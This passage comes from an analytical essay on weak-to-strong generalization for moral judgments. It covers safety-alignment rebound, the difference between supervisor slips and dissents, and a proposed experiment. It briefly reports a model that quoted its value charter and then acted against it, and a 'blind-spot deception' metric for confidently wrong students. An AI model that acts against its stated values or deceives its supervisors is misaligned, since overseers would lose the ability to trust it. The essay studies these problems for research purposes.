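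Some of these biases were barely visible before fine-tuning. On one test of whether prior beliefs distort logical judgments, the pretrained OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, where 0 means no bias. Their developers' fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50. Pretraining may therefore affect how a model responds to later training even when the pretrained model shows little bias. If the same is true of moral values, comparing a student's answers before and after training on weak labels would miss part of what it inherited from pretraining.

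### Rebound and the compression argument

Fine-tuned values can also fade when training continues. Ji and colleagues explain this rebound through data compression. If a model gives the next token a probability *p*, that token can be stored in −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text.

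They treat a model as a compressor with limited capacity, which has to handle a huge pretraining dataset *D*₁ and a small alignment dataset *D*₂. Then a still smaller dataset arrives and takes up some capacity. Sacrificing the small alignment dataset costs less overall than sacrificing the large one. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the two datasets, and *l* is the size of the new dataset relative to *D*₂, their theorem states that

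$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

where Θ means "of the same order as". With 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data changes on the order of 10,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, in which the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem assumes the model trains on all three datasets together. In practice, developers finish pretraining first and usually fine-tune without the pretraining text. The theorem also assumes a particular distribution of probabilities in the data, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as its main limitation.

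One of the two predictions they tested was resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour. They saved three snapshots during fine-tuning, then trained later snapshots to imitate earlier ones and earlier snapshots to imitate later ones. Imitating an earlier snapshot gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. However, some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different target texts, so the loss may have been lower only because the earlier snapshots' replies were easier to predict.

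To test for rebound, researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more positive or safe examples had higher positivity or safety scores before the second round, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The scores fell steeply at first, then more slowly. The initial fall was steeper in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters than in one with half a billion, and steeper in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text.

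### A pull in both directions

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different account. They split each change in a model's behaviour into a driving force, which comes from the training examples, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current predictions. Let *S* be the probability of a safe reply, and let *C* measure how concentrated the model's safe or unsafe replies are, from near 0 for great variety to 1 for a single fixed reply. In the simplest version of their theory, apart from a common factor,

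$$\text{rebound force} = (1-S)\,C_{\text{unsafe}} - S\,C_{\text{safe}}$$

With both concentrations at 0.2, the force is −0.16 when 90% of replies are safe, +0.16 when 10% are safe, and zero at 50%. It opposes whichever behaviour is currently more common. The formula doesn't include how the model behaved after pretraining.

In their experiments, models rebounded in both directions. Safe models became unsafe again, and models fine-tuned on harmful advice returned to their earlier behaviour within a few steps of training on good advice. Models trained to refuse with one fixed sentence lost their safety faster than models trained to refuse in ten styles, even when the later training used general instructions unrelated to safety.

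Huang and colleagues also found that the first round of training has a lasting effect. They trained models on safe replies, reversed the training until the safety rate was within half a percentage point of its original level, and then trained on the safe replies again. The models relearned faster when the first round had been longer. In one run with Gemma 2 2B, the average log probability per token of the safe replies was −1.376 before training. After 1,024 steps of safety training and a full reversal, it was −1.041, or about 40% more probability per token. Some of that increase could come from the reversal stage, which used similar prompts. Still, restoring a model's original behaviour evidently does not restore its original state. Baines and colleagues saw something similar using reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. Their charter-trained model sometimes quoted the charter in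 its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

### Why rebound is weak evidence for reversion

Resistance is more relevant to the hypothesis than rebound, though Ji and colleagues have weaker evidence for it. Rebound, like the hypothesis, involves a return to pretrained behaviour, but it happens when a model loses earlier value training. A student in a weak-to-strong experiment has usually had only one round of it, so it has no earlier value training to lose.

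Also, the second dataset in their rebound experiments taught the opposite of the first. Training on unsafe replies makes a model less safe whether or not anything pulls it towards pretraining. The models returned to giving unsafe answers or writing negative film reviews, neither of which resembles majority moral opinion. Most people online would presumably condemn many of those unsafe answers.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* avoids the problem of opposite data by using harmless instructions, and it directly measures distance from the pretrained model. The researchers fine-tuned safe models on 3,000 examples, chosen by how strongly they would change the model. With the strongest examples, a Qwen model finished at a distance of 0.14 from its pretrained version and 0.25 from its original safe version. With moderate examples, the distances were 0.18 and 0.17.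 A Llama model finished 0.51 from its pretrained version with the strongest examples and 0.68 with moderate ones. This is better evidence of a return towards pretraining, but the strongest examples were mostly questions with short answers and the safe models tended to be wordy, so the models may have returned to a terser style more than to earlier values.

Rebound could still be mistaken for reversion. Suppose a student learns from its supervisor that kind lies are wrong, and its developers then train it on customer service conversations. If the lesson fades, the finished model will excuse the lie about the scarf, just as it would if it had never learned the supervisor's view. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test the student right after it trains on the weak labels and again after the later training.

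## Does beating the supervisor show better moral judgment or agreement with the majority?

Suppose a student, tested right after training on weak moral labels, agrees with the benchmark's reference labels more often than its supervisor does. The student may have avoided the supervisor's careless mistakes, replaced the supervisor's values with more common ones, or done some of both. Researchers can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

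### Slips and dissents

A slip is a label the supervisor would withdraw on reflection, such as "not wrong" for the stolen wallet after misreading the story. A considered dissent is a label the supervisor would stand by even though most annotators disagree. For example, someone who objects even to kind lies would mark the scarf story "wrong".

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 stories and disagrees with the reference labels on 300 of them, 100 by mistake and 200 after careful thought. The supervisor scores 70% on the benchmark. By the supervisor's own considered view, however, 90% of the labels are right, because only the 100 mistakes are wrong. Two students then train on these labels. For simplicity, assume neither makes new mistakes on the other 700 stories.

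| | Supervisor | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips corrected | – | 40 | 80 |
| Dissents overridden | – | 120 | 80 |
| Benchmark score | 70% | 86% | 86% |
| Agreement with the supervisor's considered view | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| Agreement with the supervisor's actual labels | 100% | 84% | 84% |

With a ceiling of 90%, both students have a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.8. But student A's answers are further from the supervisor's beliefs than the labels were, while student B's are as close as the labels were.

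If a student corrects *s* slips and overrides *d* dissents, then

$$\text{change in benchmark score} = \frac{s+d}{1000}, \qquad \text{change in agreement with the considered view} = \frac{s-d}{1000}$$

Any *s* and *d* that add up to 160 give a score of 86%. There are only 100 slips to correct, so agreement with the considered view could be anywhere from 74% to 94%. Measuring that agreement as well as the score would determine *s* and *d*.

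In this example, a perfectly faithful student would correct every slip, keep every dissent and score 80%. A student can score higher only by overriding some dissents, and a perfect score requires overriding all 200. If we know roughly how often a supervisor slips, we can work out the minimum number of dissents that a high-scoring student overrode.

Measuring how often each student agrees with its supervisor wouldn't distinguish Student A from Student B. Burns and colleagues split this agreement by whether the supervisor was right or wrong according to the reference labels, but both students follow the supervisor on all 700 of the "right" labels and 140 of the 300 "wrong" ones.

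Burns and colleagues found that in a few settings, the confidence loss lowered the student's agreement with its supervisor below the student's accuracy. They interpreted this as the student learning the correct concept better than it learned the supervisor's labels. Both invented students show the same pattern, with 84% agreement and 86% accuracy. This is a good sign on science questions, but on moral questions it means the student agrees with the benchmark's annotators more than with its supervisor.

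Theories of weak-to-strong generalization have the same gap. When a supervisor disagrees with the majority after careful thought, the disagreement is systematic, so in the mathematics of Yao and colleagues it counts as another supervisor bias for the student to overcome.

### How often do people slip?

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people contradict themselves on a moral question. Participants chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They saw some pairs of patients repeatedly over ten sessions in two weeks, with only the order of presentation changed. The larger study had 82 participants. People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on pairs that divided participants.

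These figures give a rough lower limit on stable dissent, meaning answers against the majority from people who usually answered that way. On one divisive pair, 28% of answers favoured the less popular patient, and about 12% of all answers went against the participant's own usual choice. Even if all of those 12 points were slips by people who usually sided with the majority, the other 16 would come from people who usually didn't. So at least 57% of the answers against the majority were stable dissent. The same calculation gives 61% and 71% for the other two divisive pairs. On the uncontroversial pairs, slips could account for every answer against the majority.

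The invented supervisor's ratio of two dissents to one slip is therefore plausible for contested questions but not for easy ones.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the instability. When shown a window to confirm their choice, participants went back and changed it in fewer than 2% of trials. They were also less consistent on pairs they found difficult. Someone who favours one patient on six days out of ten may have no settled view for a student model to learn.

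*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more direct way to separate mistakes from real disagreement, though it was used on a language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they read everyone's explanations with the names removed and judged whether each made sense for its label. They upheld 1,712 of their own 1,933 explanations, or 88.6%. The ones they rejected are the closest thing available to a count of mistakes. But the annotators had also read their colleagues' reasons, so they may have rejected some of their own explanations because they had changed their minds.

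Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used these data to compare two definitions of error. They split what annotator *i* intends to say about item *j* into a shared part and a personal part:

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

Here *μ*<sub>j</sub> is the common reading of the item and *δ*<sub>ij</sub> is the annotator's stable departure from it. Slips add further variation. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error than other items did when "error" meant departing from the consensus, but about a third lower odds when it meant a label that the annotator later rejected. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous items from the same annotations.

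### Where the ambiguity comes from

When labels are set by majority vote, a minority answer counts as an error even if opinion is almost evenly split. In one of the kidney cases, 53% of answers favoured one patient. A panel of five people drawn from that population would vote for the same patient only about 55% of the time. A student that "corrects" its supervisor on an item like this has matched a label that is close to random.

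Benchmark makers often remove such items, as the makers of ETHICS did. Removal makes the remaining labels more trustworthy and a gain on them more likely to come from correcting slips. But the benchmark then can't show what the student does with the removed items. If the makers of the invented benchmark dropped the stories behind 180 of the 200 dissents, the supervisor would depart from the reference labels on 120 of the remaining 820 stories. A student that overrode all 20 remaining dissents would lose at most 2.4 points of agreement with the supervisor's considered view, however many dissents it overrode on the removed stories.

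Studies that include contested questions have found different results. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models giving advice on real dilemmas tended to approximate majority opinion and to miss the range of views where people disagreed. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models often matched the majority in clear cases but diverged sharply from it in contested ones. They also failed to express indecision in more than 75% of the responses where people did express it. If students trained on weak labels also diverge from the majority in contested cases, a student that falls back on a default could disagree with the majority on the questions that benchmarks leave out.

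Agreement on easier items is also weaker evidence of good judgment than it appears. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people and models label 500 ETHICS items and give reasons. Three leading chat models matched the annotators' majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (88.1%). Annotators and models that judged a commonsense story wrong chose their reasons from a list of ten principles, such as harm and honesty. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the overlap was 0.42 between annotators, 0.35 between annotators and models, and 0.69 between the three leading models. The models' reasons were much closer to one another's than to people's, but people's reasons also varied a lot, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

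Pretraining leakage adds to the problem, and Burns and colleagues call it one of the main weaknesses of their setup. The student's pretraining data may already contain the task indirectly, for example in forum questions or slight rewordings, which would make good answers artificially easy to bring out. A future model's superhuman knowledge might never have appeared in text, so the results could be too optimistic.

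If the answer to a science question leaks into the pretraining data, the test becomes easier, but the answer is still correct. For moral questions, the student's pretraining data contains the public's verdicts, and the reference labels record a verdict from some part of the same public. The student's default judgments and the standard used to grade them therefore have a common source.

Weak-to-strong gains don't require this kind of leakage. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from images without labels, and the students still closed about half the gap. A moral version of that experiment is hard to imagine because it would need a model trained on a great deal of information about people but no opinions about what they do.

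The original plan assumes that nobody needs to solve human values first, including value aggregation, the problem of combining different people's conflicting values. Appendix G.3 lists this assumption with another that matters just as much here, that a future model will have some concept, such as honesty, that is natural to it and extends to new cases in ways people would endorse. Burns and colleagues don't think either assumption is necessarily valid, and they call for testing both.

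The labels in a moral benchmark already combine people's values by majority vote, so a researcher who reports PGR on such a benchmark has accepted majority vote as the answer to the question the plan left open. The moral concept most natural to the model may also just be the majority's.

### When falling back is a good thing

A supervisor who sincerely thinks worse of people with foreign names will condemn some stories for that reason. If the student falls back on the more common view that names don't matter, it has improved on the supervisor. In the example, though, this counts as overriding a considered dissent, and it lowers the student's agreement with the supervisor's considered view. That agreement measures whether the student learned what it was taught, even when what it was taught was wrong. If all 120 considered dissents that student A overrode were prejudices, A would be the better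 of the two students.

Developers may also want the majority view. A developer who hires annotators to represent the general public isn't interested in one annotator's unusual opinions. That developer would count both careless mistakes and disagreement with the majority as errors, and could take the 86% at face value.

There is also a statistical argument for the majority, Condorcet's jury theorem. If five people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 32% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the question has a right answer and that people's errors are independent. Misclicks are fairly independent, but people pick up prejudices from one another and from the same books and websites.

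The defence therefore succeeds when there is a reason other than popularity to prefer the model's default. If the supervisor made a slip, they would agree with the correction. If the supervisor is prejudiced, a developer could appeal to a standard set beforehand, such as equal treatment. Someone also has to check what the default is, because the web majority may share the prejudice. For instance, a model pretrained only on text from 1900 could well have overridden a supervisor who thought women should vote.

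The defence fails when the developer meant to teach a considered minority view or had no good reason to reject it. For example, a religious community might train a model on its own mourning rules and get mainstream condolence etiquette instead. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that alignment can reflect majority values while placing serious burdens on minorities, and that people's preferences are evidence about what to do but not the final standard.

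An average can hide these burdens. Suppose every student behaves like student A, correcting 40% of slips and overriding 60% of dissents. For a mainstream supervisor with 100 slips and no dissents, agreement with the supervisor's considered view rises from 90% to 94%, while for the dissenting supervisor it falls from 90% to 82%. Averaged over nine mainstream supervisors and one dissenter, agreement still rises by 2.8 points.

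### Gains that depend on who is judging

If a student has acquired better judgment, its advantage should survive a change of annotators. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Each student learned from weak labels on one dataset and was then tested on the other two in the same group without further training. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama student trained on a 1-billion-parameter model's labels for the UltraFeedback dataset.

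| Test dataset | Supervisor | Student | Large model, correct UltraFeedback labels | Large model, correct labels from the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 74.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | 64.5% | 70.3% | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 62.1% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 72.6% |

The student closed 73% of the gap on its own dataset. On Anthropic Helpful, it beat its supervisor by only 0.6 points and finished 9.9 points behind a model trained on that dataset's labels.

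Most of this shortfall didn't come from weak supervision. Across all the datasets and both model families, students with plain training finished 6.4 points behind the ceiling on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 1.0 points on the dataset they were trained on. Of those 6.4 points, 5.2 would have remained if the students had learned from correct labels on the original dataset. The datasets evidently differ in what counts as a more helpful reply. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings, for instance, while Anthropic's come from people. But the prompts and reply styles also differ, so the study can't show how much of the shortfall reflects different values.

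PGR can also be misleading. On one harmlessness dataset, a student trained with the confidence loss scored about 1.2 points higher than its supervisor, but its PGR was 1,537.5% because the ceiling was only about 0.08 points above the supervisor. On another harmlessness dataset, the student did worse than its supervisor.

Le and colleagues' own method provides some support for falling back. It penalises the student for moving its internal representations away from those of the original model:

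$$L = L_{\text{weak labels}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{distance from the original model}}$$

With this penalty, the average shortfall on unfamiliar datasets dropped from 6.4 to 5.5 points. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons of gains over the supervisor. Keeping more of what the model already knew helped it match annotators whose labels it had never seen. However, the weakest penalty tested worked best and stronger ones generally did worse, so the student still had to learn from its labels. The original models had also been through instruction training. If labels from different sources tend to reflect majority opinion, a student closer to that opinion would transfer better between them even if its judgment had not improved.

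### Confidence where the supervisor is unsure

A student is most likely to supply its own answer when its supervisor is unsure. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, studied these cases in two preference datasets, using four combinations of training methods on each. They scored each model's confidence in the correct reply from 0 to 1. They then counted how many of the student's errors were confident (the student scored below 0.25) while the supervisor was unsure (it scored between 0.25 and 0.75). They call this "blind-spot deception", though the measure doesn't require any intent to deceive.

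The share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7% of the student's errors. Its correlation with the variance of the student's confidence scores was 0.929, or 0.893 without the most extreme case. Osooli and colleagues describe the evidence as exploratory because there were only eight cases. The correlation may also come partly from how the share is measured. With a variance of 0.014, typical of the lower cases, scores usually stay within about 0.12 of their average, so few can fall below 0.25. In the extreme case, the variance is 0.088 and the typical spread is about 0.30, so many more scores can fall below 0.25.

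The supervisor's training also affected the share, in ways that overall accuracy wouldn't show. When the student learned by reinforcement from the supervisor's judgments, the share on one dataset was 45.7% with a supervisor trained by reinforcement learning and 1.9% with one trained on demonstrations. On the other dataset, the supervisor trained on demonstrations produced the higher share, 16.2% compared with 7.3%.

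This measure counts only errors, so it would miss reversion on moral questions. A student that confidently falls back on majority opinion matches the reference label and is scored as correct. To detect this, researchers would have to examine every confident answer the student gives where its supervisor is unsure, and check how many it would have given before training.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

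With supervisors whose values researchers know in advance, a suitable experiment could work as follows.

1. Write two opposed rules, such as a strict one and a lenient one about kind lies, and record the answer that each rule gives to every story. One supervisor follows the rule that matches the web majority and the other follows the opposite rule.
2. Include stories on which both rules agree, such as the stolen wallet, and several hundred conflict stories on which they differ. Keep separate conflict stories for training and testing.
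3. Corrupt 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the training labels, once at random and once by a pattern. The flipped-label tests of Burns and colleagues provide a template, which also includes flips on the examples where the ceiling model was least confident or most confidently right.
4. Train base models with different defaults. Most lean in similar directions, so it may be necessary to create the difference by continuing one model's pretraining on two kinds of text, as Feng and colleagues did with partisan news.
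5. Test each student on the conflict stories before and after training, and score it by its own supervisor's rule.

The ceiling should be a model trained on the same supervisor's uncorrupted labels. A ceiling trained on reference labels would bring the majority's view back into the measurement.

The explanations predict different results on the conflict stories.

| Explanation | More random errors | More patterned errors | A different base model |
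|---|---|---|---|
| Reversion | The dissenting supervisor's student drifts to the majority answer, and the mainstream supervisor's student barely changes | Less drift, if the pattern is easy to learn | Answers follow the new model's default |
| Imitation | Both students keep their supervisor's rule, since random errors leave no pattern to copy | Both reproduce the pattern | Little change |
| Learning the intended value | Both keep their supervisor's rule | Both ignore the pattern | Little change |
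| General damage | Both fall towards 50% at the same rate | Both lose accuracy at a similar rate | Little change |

Random errors alone can't separate imitation from learning the intended value, so the experiment needs both kinds.

Comparing the two supervisors' students also separates reversion from general damage. Suppose that, on the conflict stories, a student falls back on its default for a share *q* and guesses at random for a share *r*, and otherwise follows its supervisor's rule. Let *m* be the share of these stories on which the untrained student gives the majority answer. The mainstream supervisor's student then agrees with its supervisor's rule at a rate *a*<sub>M</sub>, and the dissenting supervisor's student at a rate *a*<sub>D</sub>, where

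$$a_M - a_D = q(2m-1), \qquad a_M + a_D = 2 - q - r$$

If *m* is 0.9 and the two students score 90% and 50%, then *q* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.1, which means the students fall back on pretraining values in half the conflict stories. If both score 70%, *q* is 0 and *r* is 0.6, which means no reversion but a lot of damage. The average score is 70% in both cases. With 500 conflict stories for testing, chance variation in the difference between the students' scores would be about 6 points either way, not counting differences between training runs.

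The formula assumes that both rules are equally easy to learn. If the dissenting supervisor's student also lags when the labels are clean, researchers should subtract that lag first.

Each of the hypothesis's three claims could fail here. If *q* stayed near zero even with few or very noisy labels, students would not be staying near their priors. If changing the base model altered *q* but the untrained defaults didn't match majority opinion, the prior would matter but would not reflect the web majority. If *q* were large on the conflict stories but most of a student's benchmark gain came from corrected slips, the student would be reverting to its prior, but this would not explain most of the gain.

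*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) already used parts of this design to compare students of teachers with different value preferences. The students trained only on ordinary task data labelled by their teachers, with no explicit opinions about demographic groups. The teachers' preferences transferred to the students for every teacher, task dataset, demographic attribute and student tested, although the strength varied. If the students had reverted completely to their pretraining values, they would have ended up alike, so this is good evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis. But a consistent difference can still be small, and these teachers' labels had no added noise.

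Liu and colleagues measured how training on one value shifted others. Researchers could use the same approach to test whether a student model that learns its supervisor's judgments about kind lies also changes its judgments about broken promises, or keeps its default ones.

### Checks for ordinary studies

Most researchers won't run the full experiment, but they can test the student before it sees any weak labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measured how similar the untrained student was to its supervisor, for 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, to see whether similarity predicted the later gain. For moral questions, researchers should record the untrained student's answer to each story as well as its overall score. If it already gave the majority answer on 110 of the 120 dissents that student A overrode, the weak labels probably left its default in place,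 but if it did so on only 60, the overrides need another explanation. A plain prompt may understate what a base model knows, so the baseline test should include a short round of training on neutral examples in the same format.

Finding out whether a student has improved on its supervisor requires some new labels. Li and Cai prove, for linear learners, that unlabelled data can't settle the question. They construct two cases with the same inputs, supervisors' labels and trained students, but different correct answers. Learning from the first supervisor increases the average squared error by 1 in one case and reduces it by 3 in the other. A limited number of correct labels is enough to settle the question. For a moral task, somebody has to decide whose labels count as correct. Testing whether the student learned what it was taught requires the supervisor's own considered labels.

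The supervisor may need to review only a small number of disagreements. Suppose students A and B each disagree with the supervisor's labels on 160 stories, and the student is correcting a slip by the supervisor in a quarter of A's disagreements and half of B's. If the supervisor reviewed a random 50 of each student's disagreements, they would withdraw about 12 of their labels in A's sample and 25 in B's, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The supervisor should do the review some weeks after the original labeling, without seeing the student's answers, and the sample should also include stories on which the student and supervisor agree. When the supervisor is a small model, the person who specified its task has to do the review, because the model has no considered view to consult.

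With those figures, a study can report corrected slips and overridden dissents separately, alongside the benchmark score. It should also give the raw accuracies behind any PGR, keep contested stories in the test set, and show how the votes split. Readers could then interpret a dissent that the student overrode on a 53–47 question differently from one it overrode where 99% of people agreed.
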